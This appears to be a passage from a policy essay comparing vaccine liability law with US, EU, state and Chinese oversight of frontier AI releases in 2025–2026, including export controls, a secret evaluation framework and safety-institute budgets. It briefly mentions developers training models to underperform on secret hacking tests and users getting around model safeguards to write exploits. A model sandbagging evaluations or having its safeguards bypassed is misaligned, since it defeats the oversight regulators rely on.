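Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, anyone who wants more than $1,000 for an injury from a covered vaccine must first file a petition in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. The petition names the secretary of health and human services, not the manufacturer, as the opposing party. A special master, a kind of specialist judge, decides the case, usually within 240 days.

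The act sets out a Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the covered vaccines, the injuries associated with each, and how soon after vaccination those injuries should appear. A person whose injury matches the table does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The government has to pay unless it can prove that something else caused the injury. People with other injuries can also win, but they have to prove causation. Neither group has to show that the vaccine was defective.

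The program pays for medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, plus $250,000 for a death. It also pays claimants' lawyers, even in losing cases if the claim was reasonable. A claimant can accept the judgment and give up the right to sue the manufacturer, or reject it and go to court. The government told the Supreme Court that 99.8% of successful claimants had accepted the judgment.

An excise tax, ordinarily 75 cents a dose, funds the program. The rate doesn't depend on the manufacturer's safety record, so the tax, like the flat fee for nuclear indemnity, does not reward extra care. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her *Bruesewitz* dissent that buyers pay the tax as part of the price. The act does let the government take over a compensated person's claim and sue the manufacturer to recover what it paid, so a badly made batch could still cost the company money.

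The program also reduces what the public learns from injuries. A special master can pay a claim without asking whether the manufacturer followed its license, and claimants lack the power they would have in court to demand the company's internal documents. The regulator therefore has to use other means to find out whether the manufacturer complied.

### The limits on lawsuits

Some people reject the program's judgment and sue. Under the U.S. Code's *Standards of responsibility*, state law governs their cases except where the act overrides it. The manufacturer's protection depends on what it did wrong.

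| Claim against the manufacturer | Protection under the act | How an injured person can overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| It made the batch badly | None, once the person has been through the program | By proving the defect under state law |
| It gave doctors inadequate warnings | Courts presume the warnings were proper if the company complied with FDA requirements | By proving fraud, illegal withholding of information or, with clear and convincing evidence, negligence |
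| It did not warn the patient directly | Complete, if this is the only complaint | Not possible |
| It should have designed a safer vaccine | Complete, since *Bruesewitz* | Not possible if the vaccine was properly made and labeled |
| It deserves punitive damages | Barred if the company complied with federal requirements | By proving fraud, illegal withholding of information or other illegal activity |

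Under these rules, a manufacturer could still be sued over another Cutter incident, because a vaccine containing live virus would not have been properly prepared.

The act does better than the nuclear law on the sixth test, whether the shield depends on compliance. A reactor owner who broke the safety rules kept the liability cap, but a vaccine manufacturer that breaks FDA rules in a material way can lose its presumption that the warnings were adequate and its protection from punitive damages. This threat is believable because the rules are detailed enough for a court to compare them with what the company did. The manufacturer's license specifies how it must make the vaccine and what warnings must come with it, and the company ordinarily needs the FDA's approval to change either. More than 90 FDA regulations cover the manufacturing process, including the plumbing and ventilation.

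The weak point is that someone has to sue to prove a violation. If nearly every successful claimant accepts the program's money, few people are left to sue, and those who remain have usually already lost before a special master.

### The duties that came with the shield

Congress also gave manufacturers new duties, some of which seem to respond to Cutter. A manufacturer must keep records of how it made and tested each lot, including any significant problems. If a safety test points to a serious public hazard, the company has 24 hours to report it. Anyone who deliberately destroys or falsifies these records faces a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each occurrence, or a fine and up to a year in prison.

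In 1955 the Surgeon General had to ask Cutter to recall its vaccine. The 1986 act lets the government order a recall when a lot presents an imminent or substantial hazard, and a company that disobeys can be penalized up to $100,000 a day. Doctors and nurses have to record the manufacturer and lot number of each covered vaccine they give and report certain injuries that follow. Since 1990 these reports have gone into a national database, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System.

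If manufacturers had less to fear from lawsuits, someone else had to push for safer designs. Congress gave this last duty to the government. It directed the secretary to promote childhood vaccines with fewer and less serious side effects, set up a task force on the subject and report to Congress every two years on the actions taken.

### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

Hannah Bruesewitz received a DTP shot made by Lederle in April 1992, when she was six months old. She began having seizures within 24 hours and had more than a hundred in the next month. Her parents petitioned the compensation program in 1995. The special master ruled against them in December 2002, although the law called for a decision within 240 days. They then sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, and argued that the company should have designed a safer vaccine.

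The act bars damages for side effects that were "unavoidable", and the family argued that a side effect is avoidable if the company could have used a safer design. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–2. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that a different design could always have avoided a given side effect, so the word "unavoidable" would have no effect under the family's reading. He concluded that Congress had taken the design of a licensed vaccine as given.

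Scalia also relied on the regulatory system. A jury can tell whether a company departed from its license, but neither the act nor the FDA's regulations explain how to compare vaccine designs, and the safest design may protect fewer people from the disease. He thought Congress had sensibly left such judgments to the FDA and the National Vaccine Program, which the act created to coordinate research. He listed several substitutes for design lawsuits, including the secretary's duty to promote safer vaccines, the reporting of side effects and the FDA's power to revoke a license. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed and added that juries would mostly hear from people whose claims had already been rejected by experts in the act's compensation program.

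Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, answered that none of these substitutes does what a design lawsuit did. The FDA reviews whatever vaccine a company submits without asking whether the company could have made a safer one, and it can't revoke a license just because a better design has become possible. The CDC compares vaccines already on the market but does not issue licenses. Most childhood vaccines have only one or two manufacturers, so competition does little to force improvements. Under the majority's ruling, she wrote, no one ensures that manufacturers "adequately take account of scientific and technological advancements".

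The majority never really refuted Sotomayor's doubts about the federal agencies. Scalia called them "probably questionable, but surely beside the point", because the Court's task was to interpret the law. He also noted that the FDA had never spelled out in regulations how it decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective. So the shield is strongest against claims about a vaccine's design, where the regulator's standard is least clear.

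Sotomayor's alternative would have protected a manufacturer only if no feasible design could have removed the side effect without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. But when Scalia asked how much extra cost or lost effectiveness would count as a compromise, she could not give a number. Juries would have had to decide case by case, recreating the uncertainty that had driven manufacturers away.

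The history of vaccine designs after 1986 gives some support to both justices. A version of DTP with fewer side effects replaced the old one for all required doses by 1997, and an injected polio vaccine replaced the oral one, which very rarely caused polio, between 1996 and 2000. The first rotavirus vaccine left the market in 1999, a year after its approval, when doctors linked it to a dangerous bowel obstruction. Designs improved, and bad ones could be withdrawn, without design lawsuits. But both safer designs existed for years before American children routinely received them. Japan had been using the newer kind of pertussis vaccine since 1981, and the United States had licensed an improved injected polio vaccine in 1987. Nobody can say whether lawsuits would have sped up the change or left the country with no manufacturer.

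### The missing reports on safer vaccines

In 2011, Scalia cited the secretary's duty to promote safer vaccines, but an important part of that duty had lapsed in 1998, when the government disbanded the task force.

The neglect became widely known through a group hostile to vaccines. In August 2017 the Informed Consent Action Network, founded by Del Bigtree, filed a freedom of information request for the reports that Congress was supposed to receive every two years. It sued the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) when it got no substantive answer. Its lawyer was Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had spent years campaigning against vaccines. In July 2018 a federal judge in New York signed an agreement between the two sides stating that the department had searched its records and found no such reports, and then closed the case.

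In a press release, the Informed Consent Action Network (2018) said the department had admitted that it never submitted any reports, but the stipulation said only that the searches had found nothing. The court did not rule on whether the department had neglected its duty, and vaccine safety was not at issue in the case. Vaxopedia concedes that the department seems not to have filed the formal reports, but points out that the task force finished its own report in 1996 and that other federal committees kept studying vaccine safety throughout.

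That is a fair defense of the vaccines, but it doesn't excuse the department. The reports were Congress's way to check that the government was doing its part of the bargain. The act sets deadlines and fines for manufacturers' duties but only a deadline for the government's most important duty, and a secretary who fails to write the reports faces no penalty. The act lets anyone sue the secretary for neglecting a duty, but enforcement then depends on who cares enough to sue, and in this case the people who did distrusted vaccines altogether.

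Kennedy became secretary of health and human services in February 2025, which made the duty his. In May, anti-vaccine activists funded a lawsuit to make him revive the task force, according to the Washington Post's *HHS revives child vaccine safety panel sought by anti-vaccine activists* (2025). BioSpace's *Kennedy Revives Childhood Vaccines Safety Group, Led by NIH’s Bhattacharya* reported that the group behind the suit was Children's Health Defense, which Kennedy had co-founded. On August 14, HHS announced that it was reviving the task force, with NIH director Jay Bhattacharya as chairman and senior officials from the FDA and the CDC as members. It promised Congress a first report within two years.

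The law requires the task force, and a serious one could do some of the work that Sotomayor said nobody was doing. But David Higgins, a pediatrician at the University of Colorado, told the Post he worried that reviving it would suggest that nobody had been looking at vaccine safety. The task force's first report, due by August 2027, will give a better idea of whether its members are looking for safer designs or for reasons to discourage vaccination.

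### Political control of the regulators since 2025

The fifth test, independence, was originally about whether an industry might win over its regulator. Vaccine manufacturers now face a department run by Kennedy, a longtime opponent of their products. In September 2026 he gave the keynote speech at a conference of an anti-vaccine group he once chaired and told the audience that they had a friend in the White House, according to PBS News' *RFK Jr. speaks at conference for anti-vaccine group he founded* (2026).

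The leadership of the FDA's vaccine center changed repeatedly in 2025. Peter Marks, who had led it since 2016, resigned under pressure in March and accused Kennedy of wanting misinformation confirmed. Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor and critic of the government's COVID-19 policies, took over in May, left in July and returned in August. In November he told staff that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children and that the center would demand stronger evidence from manufacturers. Twelve former FDA commissioners publicly objected to his plans. Demanding more evidence can be good regulation, but manufacturers need to know the standard before they start trials that take years.

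Changes to vaccine recommendations have been more abrupt. The CDC recommends which vaccines children should get, and for decades it has relied on advice from an outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The American Academy of Pediatrics, which is suing Kennedy, describes the changes for COVID-19 vaccines in a court filing (2025). On May 22, 2025, Kennedy told Congress that people should not take medical advice from him. Five days later he announced on social media that the CDC would no longer recommend the shots for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. In June he dismissed all seventeen members of ACIP. The committee later lacked a quorum, according to *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum*, an article from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research center.

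In August 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for giving childhood shots at separate visits and splitting up the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. It also gave a new HHS task force a role in federal recommendations. In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF expected the order to have little immediate effect, because courts had blocked similar moves and more states were setting their own policies. The same month, Roll Call reported in *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) that the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which advises the government on vaccine policy and safety, had not met since 2024.

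The FDA still decides whether a company may sell a vaccine, and none of these recommendations does. The compensation program is more exposed to change. Kennedy said in July 2025 that he would overhaul it, and the act lets him, as secretary, change the injuries listed in the Vaccine Injury Table by regulation, after public notice and comment. For each injury he adds, the government must pay claims unless it can prove another cause, so a longer list could drain the fund even if the science had not changed. He cannot remove the manufacturers' protection from design lawsuits by regulation, because that protection comes from the act itself and the Supreme Court's reading of it.

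## Who has legal power over the release of a frontier AI model

Congress gave the FDA the power to keep a new vaccine off the market until the agency approves it. No American law gives any agency the same power over frontier AI models. Yet in the summer of 2026 the federal government kept two of Anthropic's models from the general public for eighteen days and delayed the release of one of OpenAI's. Whether a liability bargain could rely on that kind of power depends on where the power came from and how officials used it.

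### Advising, demanding, blocking and licensing

The weakest power a government body can have over a release is the power to advise. A body with only this power can test a model and tell the developer what it found, but the developer may refuse the test or ignore the result. A body that can demand information can make the developer publish documents or report accidents, and can punish a refusal. A body with the power to block can stop a particular release or order a model withdrawn, but the developer is free to release the model until officials act. Under a licensing system, releasing a model without approval is illegal.

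Blocking and licensing differ most when officials are slow or miss something. If an agency can only block, a dangerous model that it overlooks goes on sale. Licensing requires the developer to ask for permission first, as every reactor builder had to ask the Atomic Energy Commission.

| Body | Strongest power over a release | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center | Advising | Voluntary agreements with developers |
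| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Advising | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| US Commerce Department's export control bureau | Blocking, on disputed legal grounds | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| EU AI Office | Blocking | EU AI Act |
| State authorities in California, New York and Illinois | Demanding information | State laws |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Licensing in practice | Regulations in force since 2023 |

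### CAISI's voluntary agreements

The Commerce Department founded CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has little role in enforcing them. CAISI signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

Three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. CAISI evaluates their models before release and does research with the companies, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the instructions of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan. All five major American developers were then giving the government early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and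 xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

That is wide coverage for a voluntary program, and it lets officials examine models before release. But a company could withdraw without breaking the law. CAISI cannot fine a developer or force it to hand over a model or postpone a launch. UK AISI has the same limits.

CAISI also has no statute setting out its duties, so the administration can change them whenever it likes, and it did so repeatedly in 2026. In June the White House issued a directive restricting the center, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November, the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News'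 *AP sources* (2026). The center was by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

A statute would limit such changes, as the 1957 act did when President Trump ordered cuts to the nuclear regulator's advisory committee.

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to look for security holes. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that some administration officials began comparing their oversight plans to an "FDA for AI". The order Trump signed on June 2 took the opposite approach.

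The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed several agencies to create a secret benchmark for AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered and could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners.

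One clause rules out reading this part of the order as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under another, the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. So a developer could not use the order to sue officials for delaying a launch, nor could someone injured by a model use it to sue them for allowing the release.

The order is also narrow because its benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model. The order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, was only one of those to be consulted, even though CAISI had been testing frontier models since before the framework existed.

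### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newly released models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. On June 12 Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get a license before giving any foreign person access to them. The requirement applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Another American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. Without the safeguards, users could direct the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

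Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. This went well beyond what Commerce had ordered. Export law gave the department no authority over a release to Americans, and a developer that already checked its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Whether export controls stop a release therefore depends partly on how the company checks nationality when users sign up.

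On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later Commerce finished a review and lifted the controls on both models, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

Bloomberg made the letter public on June 16. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

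### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department has fairly regularly used private letters of this kind to tell chip companies that they need a license for particular sales to China, according to Just Security. Using one to control an AI model was new, and lawyers quickly found problems with it.

The biggest question was whether Anthropic had exported anything. A chatbot user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that make it work, stay on the company's computers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release of the underlying technology. Commerce itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, as long as they didn't receive the technology or source code. Mayer Brown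 also points to a bill in Congress that would give Commerce authority over remote access, which would hardly be needed if the department already had that authority.

Commerce could plausibly reply that giving access to a model resembles transferring technology if people abroad can use its answers to reproduce its abilities. Someone with access can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this.

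But the export rules already deal with a similar risk in ordinary software. Software reaches most customers as object code, the version a computer runs, and a skilled engineer can work backward from it to the source code. The rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but they make an exception for object code. The Harvard Law Review essay questions why slow, difficult extraction should count for an AI model when it doesn't count for object code.

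The letter's other legal basis fits even less well. Commerce relied on a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet it applied the restriction to all foreigners. The department could reasonably fear that Chinese or Russian intelligence would want Mythos, but that doesn't explain why it stopped a Canadian paralegal, for example, from using Fable.

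On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted, so the court may never rule on whether the order was legal. Officials can use the same method again without having defended it before a judge.

### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody could read

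OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but instead gave it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI released the model the next day.

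OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process for future releases. The framework was supposed to supply that process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that at the beginning of August the White House announced it had met its deadline but would not reveal what the framework contained or who had seen it. Officials went over the draft with companies on August 4, and only participants in the process would get the details.

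Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Other critics worried about competition, because if the government helps decide who gets a model early under private rules, it may be choosing who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The White House still had not published the framework on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

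The government has a legitimate reason to keep its hacking tests secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them, and an enemy could learn what American officials fear most. But the government could publish the rest of the procedure, including who decides, how long the decision takes, what happens when a model crosses the threshold and how to appeal.

### The September accord

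On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

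A regulator could usefully build on this structure, which covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. But the two-page accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories did accept that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He named no members. Without an act of Congress, such a board would have the same weakness as CAISI.

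### Licensing in all but name

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system that is voluntary only in name. The government decided what requirements models had to meet, who could use them early and when the public could get them. The think tank sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI very likely considered them when it agreed two weeks later to hold back GPT-5.6.

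The argument is right about the pressure on developers but weaker on how far the government's power goes. Officials delayed OpenAI's launch by thirteen days and took Anthropic's models away for eighteen, but all the models eventually reached the public. No developer has yet defied a request, so the consequences of doing so are unknown. A company willing to lose some foreign customers, or to fight in court, might well win.

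Even if the government could stop any release, a liability shield would require more. Suppose Congress capped the liability of every developer whose model the government had approved. If criminals used an approved model to break into a hospital's computers and the hospital sued the developer, the court would have to determine whether the government had approved that model, on what conditions, and whether the developer had kept to them.

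In a vaccine case, the court can answer these questions by reading the license. For GPT-5.6, it would have a press report that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model. The test for whether the model was covered is classified, and the framework is secret. The court would probably have to ask the administration whether the developer had complied, so officials could decide after an accident which companies have to pay. The Center for American Progress already worries that a president could favor companies in which he or his family has invested, and a liability shield would make that favor much more valuable.

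A license needs published criteria, written reasons and a way to challenge the decision in court. The Atomic Energy Commission's criteria were vague too, but opponents of its Fermi reactor permit could at least get a hearing and go to court. The federal government's handling of frontier models in 2026 offered none of this. If officials had refused GPT-5.6 altogether, OpenAI would have had no formal decision to appeal. The public would have had even less basis for challenging a careless approval.

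### The European Union

The European Union has a much clearer legal basis. Its AI Act puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

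The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. When it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the act, mainly the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

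The EU's AI Office can block a model. The duties it enforces are published, and developers can challenge its fines in the EU's Court of Justice. Developers can release a new model without waiting for the office's approval, so this isn't a licensing power. If the office is slow, the model will already have millions of users by the time the office acts, and a model whose weights anyone can download is practically impossible to recall.

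The European fines are large enough that they could affect whether a company follows a safety rule. In the earlier example, a company with a liability cap gained $45 million by ignoring a safety rule. If that company had $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, so ignoring the rule would be unprofitable if the chance of a maximum fine were above 7.5%.

Europe, however, has made no liability bargain, since the AI Act doesn't protect developers from lawsuits in return for compliance. A revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm from defective AI without proving negligence. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which spared developers some additional rules but did not protect them from lawsuits. Europe's combination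 of regulation and liability is close to what Shavell recommended.

### California, New York and Illinois

American states have moved faster than Congress, but mostly to make developers disclose more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest, with revenue above $500 million a year, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

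New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's attorney general enforces that state's frontier model law, SB 315.

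None of these states requires a developer to get a model approved before release. Their laws can still help, because courts, journalists and future regulators can compare a developer's conduct with its published safety plan, which could matter a good deal in a negligence suit. But the penalties are far smaller than the costs at stake. Even if it were certain to be caught, a company that saved $45 million by breaking a rule would still be $44 million ahead after paying California's $1 million maximum for one violation.

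### China

China comes closest to licensing. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The filing is formally a registration, but in practice companies wait for officials to test the service and accept the filing before they launch. The tests put heavy weight on political content, including whether a chatbot refuses forbidden questions. A company that develops a model only for research or its own use does not have to file, although a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. China's system shows that a government can review many AI services before release, but it provides little evidence about whether officials could judge the risk of a catastrophe.

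### What the Constitution would allow

A licensing law for frontier models would almost certainly end up in court. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, researchers who favor restrictions on dangerous AI, analyzed the likely challenges before the events of 2026 and concluded that licensing could survive if Congress wrote the law carefully.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that power over the release of frontier models has to come from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance, and approving every frontier model would surely qualify, according to the paper. This makes it risky to build a permanent licensing system on export law, which Congress wrote for other purposes. The administration could answer that Mythos was a national security problem, and that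 courts usually give presidents more room on national security. That argument might save a temporary order aimed at foreign spies, but it is a poor basis for deciding when Americans can use a product made in America.

A harder question is whether the First Amendment would let a regulator block a model's release. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get the government's permission before they speak. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program. A federal district court accepted that his source code was speech, and an appeals panel later ruled for him. But the full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before that court could set a binding precedent.

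Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect a model's algorithms as speech, because researchers write and discuss them with one another, but not its weights, which are billions of numbers that control what a computer does and express nothing to a human reader. They also expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help, but not the model itself as a speaker. Opponents of licensing can build on the protection for users' writing by arguing that if millions of people use a model to write and find information, an official who can withhold it has power over all of that speech.

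The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of approving it, and Trump has already issued an order against what he calls "woke AI". A law that let the agency consider only specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, would give officials less room to make such demands and make it easier for judges to catch those who did.

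Licensing does not automatically violate the First Amendment, even where speech is involved. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could require exhibitors to submit films in advance only with strict safeguards. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film and carry the burden of proof, and the court had to rule promptly. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat model licensing as this kind of administrative restraint and to allow it. They expect a law classifying AI research as secret to face much greater difficulty, because the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

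Due process is a smaller obstacle. If a law entitles developers to a license once they meet its conditions, the government cannot deny them one without a fair procedure. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. A liability shield would give developers more to lose, because losing a license could also mean losing protection worth billions of dollars.

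These constitutional safeguards are largely what a liability shield needs anyway: a law passed by Congress, limited criteria and a decision that a court can review. Mark and Scher worry, however, that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and the history of the Fermi reactor supports their concern. The fight over its permit lasted almost five years, whereas Commerce imposed and lifted its controls on Fable in less than three weeks. Unless a licensing law required courts to rule within days or weeks, most disputes over a release would end before a judge ruled.

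## Expertise, money and independence at the AI safety institutes

An agency that has to rule on a model within days of a developer's application needs staff who already know how to test such models, and it needs access to the model before launch. CAISI and UK AISI have both, at least in part. That expertise takes years to build, whereas legislators could pass a single law giving either body the power to forbid a release.

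### Two estimates of the funding gap

Press reports give two figures for CAISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million for 2026 and says UK AISI's is almost six times as large. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget.

The difference comes from a loan. Congress appropriates $10 million a year for CAISI, which also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. Transformer adds half of the loan to the appropriation to get $15 million, while the Associated Press figure matches the appropriation alone. The two reports' ratios imply similar figures for Britain, $90 million (six times $15 million) and $80 million (eight times $10 million).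 The $10 million figure is better for judging whether CAISI could do a regulator's work year after year, because the loan runs out.

The gap will probably grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised UK AISI an additional £120 million in October, or $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury did not give a period for the money, but even spread over four years it would add about $40 million a year, four times CAISI's appropriation. Some members of Congress want to raise CAISI's budget too.

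### Beside the nuclear and vaccine regulators

CAISI's headcount has to be estimated. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. DSIT, the British science and technology department that runs UK AISI, counted just over 100 technical staff there in its 2025–26 annual report. If the ratio is the same for technical staff, CAISI has around thirty.

| Body | Budget | Staff | What it covers |
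|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan (2026) | Around 30 technical staff, estimated (2026) | Five major American developers, by agreement |
| UK AISI | $80 million to $90 million, before the new money (2026) | Just over 100 technical staff (2025–26) | The major frontier developers, by agreement |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $944 million (fiscal 2025) | Roughly 2,800 (2025) | 94 power reactors, plus fuel plants and users of radioactive materials |
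| FDA's biologics center, which licenses vaccines | More than $500 million (fiscal 2024) | More than 1,000 (2024) | Vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies |

The nuclear regulator's budget is about $10 million per power reactor, as much as Congress appropriates for CAISI's work on the entire frontier AI industry. The nuclear regulator has about thirty employees per reactor. CAISI has about six technical staff for each of its five developers, and UK AISI has about twenty if it deals with the same five. The vaccine center's staff can't be divided among vaccines this way because many of them work on blood or gene therapy.

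These ratios exaggerate the gap in some ways. The nuclear commission's staff also oversee hospitals and fuel plants. The commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant because each has its own equipment, operators and history of errors. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so one team can test it for all its users. The number of releases may be a better guide to the workload. If five developers each released four frontier models a year, a staff of thirty could spend one and a half person-years on each model, and a staff of a hundred could spend five. That is a serious review, although nobody knows how much testing it takes to find a model's most dangerous flaw.

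A ratio also doesn't show what the staff are allowed to do. The Atomic Energy Commission's hazards staff had only fourteen professionals in 1956, about half of CAISI's estimated technical staff today, but no utility could build a reactor until they had reviewed its application and the commission had acted on it.

A lack of money would be easier to fix than a lack of authority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, and drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's review work. Taxpayers fund CAISI and UK AISI, but a licensing law could also charge AI developers fees, which they could easily afford.

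### What the testers can do

CAISI is small, but according to Transformer it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute have similar backgrounds. According to the institute's own website, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

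CAISI's work on a Chinese model gives some idea of what its staff can do. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and let anyone download its weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report dated July 8, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Overall, it was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which put it six months behind. At hacking, it was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a gap of four months.

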